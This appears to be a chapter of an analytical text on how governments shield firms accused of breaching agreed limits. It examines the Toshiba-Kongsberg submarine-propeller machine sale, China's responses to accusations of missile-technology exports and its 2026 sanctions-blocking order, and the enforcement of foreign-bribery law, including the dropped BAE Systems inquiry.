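A milling machine shapes metal with a rotating cutter, guided by a computer called a numerical controller. The number of axes is the number of motions the controller can direct at once. A large propeller blade curves in several directions, so cutting it accurately takes many axes. An accurately cut blade is smoother and makes less noise in the water, which helps a submarine avoid detection because navies find submarines by listening for them. CoCom therefore banned the sale to the Soviet bloc of milling machines with more than two axes.

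Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines under a contract worth about $17 million. Each stood two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, introduced the Soviet buyers, and the large trading house C. Itoh handled the export. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviet Union four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million, without Kongsberg.

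Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar Soviet offer in the mid-1970s, and a French rival apparently took the order. When the Soviets came back in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". Time quoted this from an investigation that an American law firm conducted for Toshiba Corporation.

An exporter in Japan could ask MITI to certify that a product fell outside the CoCom list. Toshiba Machine got this certificate by renaming its MBP-110 model the TDP 70/110 and describing it as a two-axis boring and turning machine for an electricity utility in Leningrad. It shipped the machines with two-axis controls, and Kongsberg's staff converted them on arrival. When Soviet engineers visited the factory in Japan, the company demonstrated the simple functions during working hours and the full capability after everyone else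 had gone home.

MITI missed this partly because it did not verify the application. According to the Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), officials assumed that applications were truthful except in special cases, and they trusted a big trading company. Nobody noticed that the model on the application was missing from the company's sales brochures, or that the machine on the dock was a different one. About 40 people worked on these controls, in a ministry whose main job was to promote exports. A police official told The Christian Science Monitor (*Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*) that whenever the police had asked MITI about a suspicious sale, "they always said the thing was not against Cocom."

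The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri reported that a MITI official had written a memo advising Toshiba Machine how to get around the export rules. The court treated MITI as a victim of deception, and the allegation remains unproven. If it is true, the ministry had its own reason to avoid a thorough inquiry.

### An insider's letter and a closed inquiry

Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. Kazuo Kumagai had worked in Wako Koeki's Moscow office, and some of the machines' software passed through that office in 1984. Japanese officials said that in December 1985 he threatened to reveal the sales unless someone paid him, and wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had discovered the sale from a series of clues. Both accounts may be true, and the Tokyo court accepted that Kumagai had told CoCom. He was right about the sale whatever his motives, which is one argument for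 a treaty that protects informants.

CoCom had no investigators, and the allegation went to MITI, the ministry that had approved the exports. MITI questioned Toshiba Machine in early 1986. The people involved agreed to submit a false report and destroy their papers, some of which were burned in the factory furnaces. MITI believed the company and closed the case. A chronology by the company TIMEWELL dates the closure to March 1986 and gives the ministry's finding as "no clear grounds for suspecting illegal exports".

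American officials then raised the matter with Japan several times in private, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's in-house journal by an officer who worked on the affair. Japan denied the allegations when the United States first raised them in the first half of 1986. In December Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defence, returned with better intelligence, which Tokyo rejected, relying on information from Toshiba. In January 1987 the Americans announced their evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Japan denied involvement again in February or March.

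In early 1986 MITI may have been credulous, since it had one man's letter against a company's denial. The later refusals are much harder to excuse, because a close ally had presented intelligence and the Japanese government checked it by asking the firm under suspicion. That fits the first method of shielding, not looking, although no available evidence establishes that officials knew the denials were false.

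### From the press reports to the verdict

On 20 March 1987 The Washington Times reported the sale, and members of Congress took an interest. MITI reopened its inquiry, and Toshiba Machine again sent it false statements, stamped with the company president's seal, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. This time the police also got involved, and on 30 April they raided 14 of the company's offices and residences and took away two roomfuls of evidence. Under questioning, the employees began to admit what they had done.

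A chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) lists the raid and the events that followed. On 15 May MITI banned Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year, the longest ban the law then allowed, and the company's president resigned. Police arrested two of its executives on 26 May. On 1 July the chairman and president of the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, also resigned, although the group maintained that it had known nothing about the sale.

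The trial opened in September. On 22 March 1988 the court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and sentenced the two executives to ten months and one year in prison. It suspended both sentences for three years. The company did not appeal.

### How light the penalties were

Prosecutors never charged anyone with selling the machines. They had three years from each shipment to do so, and Toshiba Machine shipped the four large machines between December 1982 and June 1983, so the deadlines fell between December 1985 and June 1986. Kumagai's letter arrived just as the first deadline was passing. If MITI closed its inquiry in March 1986, prosecutors still had about three months to bring charges over the last shipment.

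The prosecutors could still bring charges over the company's later exports. Soviet engineers had complained about the machines, and in June and July 1984 Toshiba Machine supplied 12 cutter heads and new software free of charge. An employee of another trading company carried the software to Moscow in her handbag without knowing what it was for. TIMEWELL's chronology dates the indictment to 15 June 1987, which would be five days before the deadline for charges over the cutter heads.

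It is less clear why nobody faced charges over the five-axis machines. The Los Angeles Times, in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, reported that the time limit for prosecution had expired for all eight machines. But The Christian Science Monitor dated the second shipment to 1984. If so, at least part of it could still have been open to prosecution when the police acted. The judgment discusses only the four large machines.

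The large machines had sold for about 4,125 million yen, so the fine was roughly one two-thousandth of the price. In dollars it was closer to one eleven-hundredth of the $17 million contract, because the yen had risen sharply in the meantime. The time limit explains much of the gap. The law allowed a fine of up to three times the value of the illegal exports, which would have been more than 12 billion yen for the machines but perhaps 70 million for the cutter heads, which had cost only 23 million yen to make. The court's fine was far below even the lower ceiling.

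The judges rejected the defendants' claim that they had not known they needed permission, and blamed the company for damaging Japan's relations with its allies. They were lenient with the two executives because the men had followed orders without personal gain, while others involved would only lose their jobs. The judges also found no proof that the sale had endangered international peace. American officials would have disagreed, but they had contradicted each other on whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the machines arrived. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Toshiba's staff said they had seen a French machine cutting a similar propeller in the same Leningrad factory.

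MITI's one-year ban hurt the company far more than the fine did. King's College London reports an estimated cost of over $100 million, about 12 percent of the company's exports, although MITI later lifted the ban for China. The ministry's treatment of the trading companies is harder to understand. It barred C. Itoh, which Toshiba Machine had apparently deceived, from exporting machine tools to the communist bloc for three months, but sent a warning letter to Wako Koeki, which knew about the deception.

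By comparison, in 1989 a Tokyo court fined a small company, Prometron Techniques, 5 million yen for sending hafnium wire worth 22 million yen to East Germany, according to a list of cases from the National Academies. Prometron's president also received a two-year suspended sentence. The fine was more than a fifth of the value of the wire, while Toshiba Machine's was about a twelfth of the value of the goods in its indictment. The comparison is rough because the Prometron ruling came after the scandal had changed official attitudes, but it does not suggest that the larger firm was treated more harshly.

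### What changed Tokyo's conduct

Press reports and the interest they stirred in Congress were enough to bring about the raid, the export ban and the arrests before the Senate held any vote. On 30 June the Senate then approved a ban on most Toshiba imports, by 92 votes to 5 according to The Christian Science Monitor. Estimates of what the group stood to lose ranged from $2.3 billion to $4 billion a year.

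In July the MITI minister, Hajime Tamura, made an emergency trip to Washington. He called the sale an "unforgivable criminal act", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sale ‘Criminal,’ Japanese Says*, and promised heavier penalties, more inspectors and joint research on detecting submarines. The cabinet approved a bill on 31 July that became law on 4 September.

The new law corrected several of the weaknesses that the case had exposed:

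- It raised the maximum prison term from three years to five, which also extended the time limit for prosecution to five years.
- It raised the longest export ban from one year to three, and the maximum fine from three times the value of the goods to five.
- It made attempted violations a crime. Previously prosecutors could act only on exports that had taken place.
- It gave MITI explicit power to restrict exports of goods for the sake of international security, which removed the doubt that the 1969 ruling had left.

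MITI increased its export-control staff from 40 to 103 in about a year and set up a council of senior officials to review sensitive applications. The ministry urged companies to adopt internal control programmes, and nearly 2,200 had done so by about 1990.

Japanese critics called the law "An Amendment to Persuade the U.S.A.", according to the Waseda case note, and there were reasons to doubt that it would last. MITI still decided whether to consult other ministries about a case, and Japan had tightened its controls under American pressure once before. The CIA's *Japan*, an assessment with information up to November 1983, described that earlier round as a major shift in policy. Toshiba Machine had shipped the last of its large machines only five months before that date.

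Still, MITI's behaviour did change. In August 1987 the US government tipped off the ministry about two small trading firms that were selling electronic equipment to China. MITI investigated, found more evidence and took the case to the police the following April, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Special Japanese team probes illegal technology transfers*. Officials denied any connection with the sanctions then before Congress. The firms did almost all their business with China and were hardly national champions, so the case is weak evidence of how MITI would have treated another large manufacturer.

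An accusation against Toshiba Corporation itself would have been a better test of shielding. In August 1987 the CIA found what its officer called "strong—but not conclusive—evidence" that the parent company had been passing microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Tokyo promised a complete investigation and replied within weeks that Toshiba had done nothing wrong. Tokyo may have been shielding the company again, or its answer may have been correct. American officials disagreed, and General Colin Powell reportedly left a briefing worried about how thin the case was.

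### Norway and its state-owned firm

Norway acted before Japan did, even though the Norwegian state owned Kongsberg and so had a more direct interest in its company than Japan had in Toshiba Machine. Norway's prosecutor general ordered a police investigation on 27 February 1987, after the Americans had announced their evidence at CoCom and three weeks before the story reached the press. By the end of April, the government had announced the closure of Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, including its Moscow office. The police had charged the subsidiary's sales manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities, and the parent company had a new chief executive. Kongsberg also stopped all trade with the Warsaw Pact countries.

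Norway's criminal investigation led to even less than Japan's. The time limit for export offences was two years, and it expired on 4 June, the day after the investigation ended. The police had investigated eight people and charged one, although a separate charge of falsifying documents was still possible. King's College London notes that investigators were reluctant to dig deeper because of Kongsberg's links to the state. The government then proposed a new law with a ten-year time limit and up to five years in prison.

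State ownership did not stop Norway from acting, and may have made it easier to close the subsidiary and change the management. It may also have protected the people higher up. Norway was also exposed to American pressure. Kongsberg sold almost nothing to American consumers, but it was developing Penguin missiles for the US Navy, and some members of Congress wanted to ban the Pentagon from buying them.

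### Why the final sanctions were milder

The US Senate rejected a permanent ban on both companies' sales in the United States by 78 votes to 19. It then passed an amendment by Senator Jake Garn that would have barred imports from Toshiba, Kongsberg and their affiliates for two to five years and excluded them from government contracts. In spring 1988, negotiators from the two chambers agreed on weaker sanctions. Imports from Toshiba Machine would stop for three years, while Toshiba Corporation would be barred only from selling to the US government for the same period. Congress passed the trade bill with sanctions in August, and President Reagan signed it.

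The Reagan administration had opposed mandatory sanctions throughout. The State Department argued in position papers that Japan and Norway had just strengthened their controls, and that governments would be less willing to cooperate if they faced costly foreign penalties anyway. Other countries might also retaliate against American firms. Paul Freedenberg, a senior Commerce Department official, told businessmen in Tokyo that many US companies had broken CoCom's rules as well, according to Tech Monitor. In a statement of 18 September 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987), the White House blamed weak national controls and said that allied governments were responsible for fixing them.

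Toshiba's American customers probably mattered at least as much. AT&T, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola and Xerox were among the companies that lobbied against the Garn amendment. Toshiba was the only supplier of the printer for Apple's desktop publishing system, and it employed about 4,000 people in the United States. Banning the whole company would therefore have hurt the United States too, and limiting the ban to the subsidiary avoided most of that harm. The narrower ban was also easier to defend as fair, because nobody had proved that the parent company knew about the milling machines.

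Tokyo objected even to the milder terms. Tamura called it "deplorable" that the United States would add its own sanctions to Japan's punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. Japanese officials argued that stopping sensitive exports was their responsibility and that outside penalties would set back their work. CoCom did leave enforcement to each member, and the machines contained no American goods or technology that could have brought the sale under US law. Wrubel agreed that the United States should wait until it had judged Japan's own response inadequate. But Japan had weakened its argument by failing to investigate properly in 1986. Tokyo rejected American evidence for a year before it acted, and a Japanese court had just imposed a token fine.

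The administration was probably right that punishing a government after it has reformed gives other governments less reason to cooperate. Yet private requests had achieved nothing until the press and Congress became involved, and the next government would not take a threat seriously if Congress never carried it out. The compromise partly addressed both concerns, though more as a result of bargaining than planning. A treaty could specify in advance which market access a state's firms would lose, and for how long.

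### Leverage over an ally

Private complaints did Japan almost no harm, so S, the penalty in the rule of thumb for when a government will shield a firm, stayed close to zero through 1986. In 1987 it rose to billions of dollars in lost sales for one of the country's largest companies, and could have grown. The United States accounted for about 38 percent of Japan's trade and the Soviet Union for 1.3 percent. Japan also relied on its American alliance for defence, and the Soviet submarines at issue threatened both countries.

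Japan had little to lose by punishing Toshiba Machine. The company made good machine tools, but Japan's security didn't depend on it as Pakistan's did on Khan's laboratory, and the executives on trial had no state secrets to reveal. The United States also wanted nothing from Tokyo in 1987 urgently enough to drop the matter. Pressure of this kind would probably have much less effect on a rival that traded less with the accuser, or on a government that considered the firm essential to its defence.

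## Denial and blocking rules in China's response to accusations against its firms

Japan gave way over Toshiba Machine because it depended on the United States for trade and defence. China depends on the United States much less and sees it as a rival. When Washington accuses a Chinese firm of selling weapons technology, Beijing normally denies the charge and disputes America's right to punish the firm. For a long time it responded only with public statements and diplomatic complaints. In 2021 it adopted rules against complying with foreign sanctions, and in May 2026 it ordered companies to ignore American sanctions on five oil refiners.

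### A state arms maker and a trader in Dalian

Poly Technologies is an arms company within a large state-owned group. A department of the Chinese army and a state investment company founded it in 1984, according to Lincy's testimony to a US congressional commission, *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"* (2021). Lincy directs the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the weapons trade.

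On 11 February 2013 the United States barred Poly from American government contracts and from buying American military equipment for two years. It relied on a US law against supplying Iran, North Korea or Syria with goods for missiles or weapons of mass destruction. The Associated Press (2013), in *China denounces US sanctions against companies*, reported the Chinese Foreign Ministry's reply the next day. The ministry said the sanctions violated the norms of international relations and that China strongly enforced its own non-proliferation laws. An unnamed company official denied that Poly had ever exported weapons to a country under UN sanctions. The article does not identify the goods or which of the three countries allegedly received them, so an outsider could hardly judge who was right.

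The case of Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, is much better documented. Li traded from Dalian, a port in north-east China. The US State Department sanctioned his first company in 2004, according to King's College London's *Wanted* (2014). American officials first urged Beijing to act against him in about 2006, according to The Daily Beast's *Tehran's Chinese Missile Man*. The German broadcaster DW says that American presidents later made the same request in person.

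Li sold Iran high-strength steel and graphite, as well as gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure a missile's motion. In 2011 he reportedly agreed to supply 1,500 of these instruments, enough for about 500 missiles, according to Iran Watch's *Li Fang Wei*, a profile on a Wisconsin Project website. The buyer was the Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group, which runs Iran's solid-fuel missile programme and was under UN sanctions.

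New York prosecutors indicted Li in 2009 for misusing Manhattan banks, and federal prosecutors followed in April 2014. The US government seized nearly $7 million from his front companies and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Two days after the federal indictment, Foreign Ministry spokesman Qin Gang rejected the charges. RFE/RL quoted him as saying that China opposed the United States "invoking its domestic law" to sanction Chinese companies. *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018) used Chinese court and company records to show that Li was still active in China. The State Department sanctioned him twelve times between 2010 and May 2019. No public record shows that a Chinese court has tried him for these exports.

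Li was not a national champion, and closing his business would have had little effect on Chinese industry. In the rule of thumb for when a government will shield a firm, L, the loss from holding him to account, was therefore small. But ignoring him also had few consequences for China. *The talented Mr Lee* (Gibson, 2024) reviews a book on the case by four German journalists, who concluded that the United States held back over Li to maintain its engagement with China. A government can therefore leave a firm alone for years without valuing it much, as long as the firm's accusers don't press the matter.

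### From state sales to private sellers

In the 1980s and early 1990s, Chinese state companies made the important sales themselves, so nobody could plausibly present the deals as a trader's private business. Poly negotiated the sale of 36 intermediate-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988. In 1994 and 1995, another state company shipped 5,000 ring magnets, which stabilise centrifuges, to A.Q. Khan's laboratory in Pakistan.

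Lincy argues that this changed from the mid-1990s, as state companies came closer to international norms and small private firms and individuals took over much of the sensitive trade. These sellers mostly deal in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and some of the goods fall just below the technical thresholds for export controls. She says the government neither prevents nor punishes this trade.

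When a state company makes a sale, investigators can look for a government order behind it. A private trader may never have received one, so a foreign accuser has to show a failure of due diligence instead. To shield sellers in the 1980s, the government would have had to conceal its own decisions, but now it only has to leave the traders alone.

The shift is incomplete. In 2017 the US Treasury sanctioned Wuhan Sanjiang, a subsidiary of a state missile group, for selling Iran navigation equipment and sensors worth more than $1 million. Lincy's evidence of official passivity is also limited, because it consists largely of cases in which nobody outside China saw any action. Chinese police could have warned or detained some of these traders without announcing it.

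One of Lincy's cases is stronger evidence because a court examined it. Between 2005 and 2012 a Chinese businessman, Sihai Cheng, supplied thousands of items to an Iranian firm involved in uranium enrichment. They included hundreds of American pressure transducers, gauges that centrifuges need. He obtained them through front companies in China that posed as the final users. British police arrested him in London in 2014, and an American court later sentenced him to nine years in prison. According to Lincy, China took no action against him or his accomplices, and its officials reportedly objected to American enforcement against Chinese nationals.

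### Where the legal objection holds and where it fails

The wording of Beijing's reply has hardly changed in over a decade. Officials say that China's controls are strict, the accusation is unproven, and American sanctions have no basis in international law. In May 2026 the United States sanctioned three more firms, accusing them of enabling Iran's military operations. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China had always required its companies to obey the law and would protect their interests (Lee and Bu, 2026, *China opposes US sanctions over Iran, pledges to protect firms*).

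The objection to unilateral sanctions is a strong one. China never agreed to the American laws, so defending a firm against them is not shielding. China also doesn't belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement whose members limit exports of missiles and their parts. It applied to join in 2004, but the members rejected its application. China promised to align its own control lists with the regime's, though Lincy notes that it has not fully done so. Exporting a missile part on the MTCR list may therefore break a Chinese political promise or regulation without breaking any treaty.

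American accusations can also be wrong. *Alternate Realities* (Hawes and Li, 2023) examined a list of alleged Chinese military companies whose shares the US government had barred Americans from buying. Of the 44 firms listed by January 2021, three sued. The phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung won injunctions, and the government dropped the third from its list. The list did not concern exports to Iran, so it is weak evidence about Poly or Li, but it gives Chinese officials some reason to ask for proof.

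The same objection is weaker against some of the measures. A two-year ban on selling to the US government is close to a refusal to do business, which generally requires no foreign consent. The charges against Li concerned payments through banks in New York, which American courts can judge without applying American law in Dalian. China had no extradition treaty with the United States and did not have to hand him over, but it could have tried him itself.

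China also had a duty to act under UN resolutions. It supported UN sanctions on Iran in 2006, and Li's reported customer was on the UN list. Resolution 1540 also requires China to enforce its export controls against private sellers. The complaint about American domestic law therefore leaves out the most important question, whether Li had sold missile parts to a buyer that China had agreed to sanction. Poly's case depends on the goods involved. The American law covered items on the MTCR list or the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states that China joined in 2004. A sale of nuclear goods could have broken a commitment that China had made, but outsiders do not know what Poly allegedly sold.

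China's objection to unilateral sanctions is weakest over North Korea, because the Security Council set the limits there. The Council banned North Korean coal exports, but a UN panel of experts found that from January to September 2020 North Korea shipped over 2.5 million tonnes of coal into Chinese territorial waters, where its vessels transferred coal to Chinese-flagged ships bound for Chinese ports. The Council also capped North Korea's imports of refined petroleum. When others accused North Korea of exceeding the cap, Beijing could not call the limit unilateral and instead said the evidence was insufficient. Lincy points out that Chinese-flagged vessels had delivered some of the fuel.

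### From press statements to a blocking order

In 2021 China's Commerce Ministry, with the cabinet's approval, issued blocking rules against foreign laws that it believes reach unjustifiably beyond their own territory. The same year the legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which provides for retaliation against foreign sanctions and lets firms harmed by them sue those who carry them out.

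The ministry left the blocking rules unused for five years. Fortune's *China's unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) describes how Beijing publicly condemned American sanctions but quietly let its largest companies comply, because they needed access to the American financial system. In April 2026 the United States sanctioned Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian over its alleged purchases of Iranian oil. Earlier American measures had hit smaller refiners, but Hengli is one of the largest and most modern private ones. On 2 May the ministry prohibited anyone from recognising, enforcing or complying with the sanctions on Hengli's refinery and four other companies.

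Such an order works through several steps:

1. The US Treasury puts a refiner on its blacklist. This freezes the refiner's American assets and forbids Americans to deal with it. Foreign companies that keep dealing with the refiner risk secondary sanctions, which penalise a third party for its business with a blacklisted one.
2. The Commerce Ministry decides that the sanctions unlawfully restrict normal trade between China and a third country, in this case Iran.
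3. It issues a prohibition order that names the protected companies. Within China, the order is meant to strip the foreign sanctions of legal effect.
4. A company that cannot afford to obey the order may apply for an exemption, on the ground that obeying would cause it exceptional hardship.
5. If a company drops the refiner without an exemption, the refiner can sue it in a Chinese court for its losses. The government can also retaliate.

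The ministry's order concerns unilateral American sanctions on oil trade, not any arms control treaty. The ministry said the ban did not affect China's international obligations, according to Asia News Network's *Beijing bans US sanctions on five Chinese companies, signals legal recourse* (2026). Hengli says it has never traded with Iran and that its suppliers guarantee its oil does not fall under American sanctions. These claims are hard to check because Chinese customs data have recorded no Iranian oil for several years, although China is the largest buyer.

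The order therefore reflects a dispute over jurisdiction rather than a case of shielding. It matters here because a government that can make compliance with a foreign measure unlawful can also discourage banks, suppliers and auditors from helping a foreign inquiry. The ministry decides which foreign measures are unjustified, so little besides its own restraint would keep it from using the rules against a law that enforced a limit China had accepted.

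### A bank between two laws

If a European bank with a Shanghai branch keeps lending to Hengli, the US Treasury may cut it off from dollar payments. If the bank calls in its loan because of the sanctions, Hengli can sue the branch, and a Chinese court can seize the bank's assets in China. Hengli's parent company planned for credit lines of 235 billion yuan (about $34 billion) across the group in 2026, so a lender's losses could be large either way.

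The bank could ask the Commerce Ministry for an exemption, which would mean seeking China's permission to obey American law. It could also settle payments in yuan, which American authorities find harder to see, but this would reduce the risk, not remove it. Or it could let the loan run out and cite ordinary commercial reasons, if it can do so convincingly. This last option is probably the most attractive, and it is difficult for a Chinese court to punish.

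Most multinationals forced to choose openly between American and Chinese law would follow American law, according to *Strategic Ambiguity*, an article by the analyst Cheri Pong published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Over 80 percent of foreign-exchange transactions involve the dollar, while the yuan accounts for less than 4 percent of cross-border payments. A company with most of its assets in China and few dollar dealings might reasonably follow Chinese law instead.

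Lawsuits can still be costly for companies that stop dealing with sanctioned Chinese firms. In 2023 a Chinese marine engineering company under American sanctions sued a foreign supplier that had stopped paying it, and the Nanjing Maritime Court froze one of the supplier's ships. The supplier got the US Treasury's approval to post a $13.8 million guarantee, and the plaintiff received the money in November 2024. In effect, the supplier needed clearance from both legal systems to recover its ship. The case predates the first blocking order, but it gives some idea of what a firm that cuts ties with Hengli might face.

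The Chinese government has not applied the order strictly. Its financial regulator reportedly asked banks to suspend new loans to Hengli's refinery while they reviewed their exposure, even though the Commerce Ministry had forbidden compliance with the sanctions. Neither the government nor Hengli had taken action against any company by the time Pong wrote. She concludes that Beijing wants to signal defiance and keep its discretion. This seems right so far, but the order was only months old, and one lawsuit against a large foreign bank would make others reassess their risk.

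### When Beijing has acted

China has tightened its controls several times, usually when the United States was threatening a penalty or offering something in return. In 1996, while the United States was considering sanctions over the ring magnets, China promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside international inspection, and the United States dropped the matter. In 1997, China agreed with the United States to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran. In November 2000, it pledged not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, and the United States waived sanctions in exchange. China published missile export regulations in 2002.

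These promises changed the behaviour of state companies, though not perfectly. Lincy writes that major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles ended with these commitments, and that state companies no longer export fissile material or the equipment to make it without IAEA safeguards. She also reports exceptions, including an alleged transfer of more accurate missiles to Saudi Arabia in 2007. China acted partly because of American pressure, and partly because it wanted a better international reputation and membership of the export-control groups.

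China may have acted against Li, though nobody has confirmed it. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) reviews the evidence in a German documentary that he was arrested in 2019 and imprisoned. His older brother told undercover reporters that he could not reach him, and a neighbour in Dalian said he was in jail. American officials who had talked about Li for years also stopped doing so at about that time. Each clue is weak alone, but together they make a detention fairly likely. Some media reports say the charge was smuggling, which may or may not mean the Iranian sales. If Beijing did punish him for those sales, it lost most of the deterrent effect by not announcing it.

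Li's business seems to have outlasted his disappearance. In 2023 American prosecutors charged an associate, Xiangjiang Qiao, with a scheme to supply Iran with isostatic graphite, a material for rocket nozzles, from March 2019 to September 2022. *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* (Cheng, 2024) describes two payments in the case, of $6,255 and $8,840. These sums are small, and the film crew that visited the network's factory in August 2021 found rusted machinery and nobody at work. However, company records from 2023 list at least eight employees, and Li's younger brother, who owns 76 percent of the firm, said the factory was running. If the authorities did arrest Li over missile exports, they apparently let the company that made the graphite stay in business.

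Other sellers have become more open. Hindustan Times' *China is still supplying drone factories in Iran, Russia despite U.S. sanctions* reported that in March 2026 a Chinese company emailed an offer of attack-drone engines to the researchers who run Iran Watch, apparently by accident. The sender said the company had exported none to Iran or Russia. The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* (2026) cites Iranian customs data showing about 1,300 air shipments from China of dual-use components for drones and missiles in the first half of 2026, all for Iran's Defence Ministry.

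Governments dispute whether these shipments broke an agreed limit. UN restrictions on Iran's missile work expired in 2023. Britain, France and Germany used a special procedure in September 2025 to bring back the older UN sanctions, but China denies that this had any legal effect. Beijing can therefore describe the trade as a matter only of American law, while European governments can call it a breach of Security Council resolutions.

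## How often governments punish their own firms in bribery and car-emissions cases

Khan, Toshiba Machine and the Chinese missile traders became famous because a home state acted late or not at all, and another government complained loudly enough for journalists to notice. These cases show how governments shield firms, but they cannot show how often it happens.

Famous cases could make shielding look more or less common than it is. When a regulator finds a breach and fines the firm, few people outside the industry hear of it, so shielding may look too common. But outsiders don't hear about successful shielding either. Suppose 100 firms break an agreed limit, and their governments punish 80 and shield 20, of which outsiders discover five. A newspaper reader would know of five shielded firms and perhaps two or three punished ones, and could not use these to calculate the true shielding rate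 of 20 percent.

A better estimate requires many breaches of the same rule by firms from many countries. Bribery of foreign officials is probably the best available sample, because dozens of states have promised under one treaty to punish it and the United States has often investigated other countries' firms independently. Unlike a weapon or an AI model, a bribe gives the home state no new capability, but it can win contracts for companies that governments value highly.

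### A treaty that forbids favouritism

The United States banned the bribery of foreign officials in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). American companies complained that their foreign rivals could still pay bribes, and Washington pressed other governments to adopt the same rule. This led to the Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Governments signed it in 1997 and it took effect in 1999. Each party must make it a crime to bribe a foreign official for business, and enforces that law against its own firms.

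The parties to the *Convention on Combating Bribery* expected to be tempted not to punish their own firms. If every other country enforces the ban, a government that ignores its own firms' bribes helps them win contracts at the others' expense. Article 5, in the treaty text on the Latvian legislation site Likumi.lv, therefore states that investigations and prosecutions "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest", by the possible effect on relations with another state, or by the identity of the people or companies involved.

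Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention addresses shielding more directly than most treaties do, but it leaves investigations subject to each party's own rules and principles, which in many countries give prosecutors wide discretion. The legal scholar Brewster points out in *The Domestic and International Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* that the treaty also does not specify what resources a state must devote to enforcement. She finds the duty to pass a law quite clear but the duty to enforce it somewhat ambiguous.

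The convention relies on peer review to expose weak enforcement. Its Working Group on Bribery, made up of member states' representatives, reviews each country in successive phases that include a visit, then publishes findings that the country cannot veto. This makes a poor record harder to hide, but the group cannot fine anyone. In 2022 it gave Spain 70 recommendations. By the follow-up report, Spain had carried out 15 in full, 21 in part and 34 not at all, according to the National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). Peer review of AI rules could have the same weakness.

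### Twenty-five years of enforcement

By the end of 2024, the 46 parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). They had imposed another 201 sanctions in civil and administrative cases. The criminal total for companies averages about a dozen a year, across countries that account for over two-thirds of world exports. Sixteen of the parties had never reported any sanction.

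The campaign group Transparency International grades countries on how actively they have recently enforced laws against foreign bribery. Its most recent edition, *Exporting Corruption 2022* (Dell and McDevitt, 2022), covers 47 exporters from 2018 to 2021. Countries earn points for opening investigations, filing charges and concluding cases with sanctions. Major cases count for more, and scores are adjusted for each country's share of world exports. Only the United States and Switzerland, with 11.8 percent of exports between them, counted as active enforcers, down from seven countries with 27 percent in the 2018 edition. Twenty countries, with 39.8 percent of exports, showed little or no enforcement.

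The 39.8 percent figure needs some care because almost half of it comes from China, Hong Kong, India and Singapore, none of which belongs to the OECD convention. All four do come under a UN convention that requires states to criminalise foreign bribery. The pandemic also slowed investigations during half of the period.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how many bribes each country's firms paid. A country with no cases may be shielding its companies, or its companies may rarely sell to governments that demand bribes. Luxembourg and Finland opened no investigations in the four years, but that is not enough to conclude that either was protecting a bribing firm. Japan's record is more suspicious, since it had 3.6 percent of world exports and opened just two investigations. The figures show that enforcement is patchy and often weak, but calculating a rate of shielding would require knowing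 how governments behaved when they had good evidence of bribery.

### BAE Systems and the Saudi threat

The British government had such evidence, or was close to having it, when it stopped an inquiry into BAE Systems, the country's largest arms manufacturer. According to a High Court judgment (2008), the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and corruption, investigated the company from 30 July 2004 to 14 December 2006 over alleged bribery in the Al-Yamamah contracts, under which Britain supplied military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. As investigators sought access to Swiss bank accounts, Saudi Arabia threatened to end its intelligence and diplomatic cooperation with Britain. BAE also lobbied against the inquiry. The SFO's director dropped it on government advice, and ministers said the reason was national security, not trade.

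Two campaign groups, The Corner House and Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision in court. In April 2008 the High Court ruled that the director had acted unlawfully by giving in to the threat, but on 30 July the House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned that ruling. The law lords called the threat "ugly and obviously unwelcome", according to The Corner House's *Serious Fraud Office win appeal in the House of Lords* (2008), but held that the director could judge protecting British lives to outweigh the public interest in pursuing the case.

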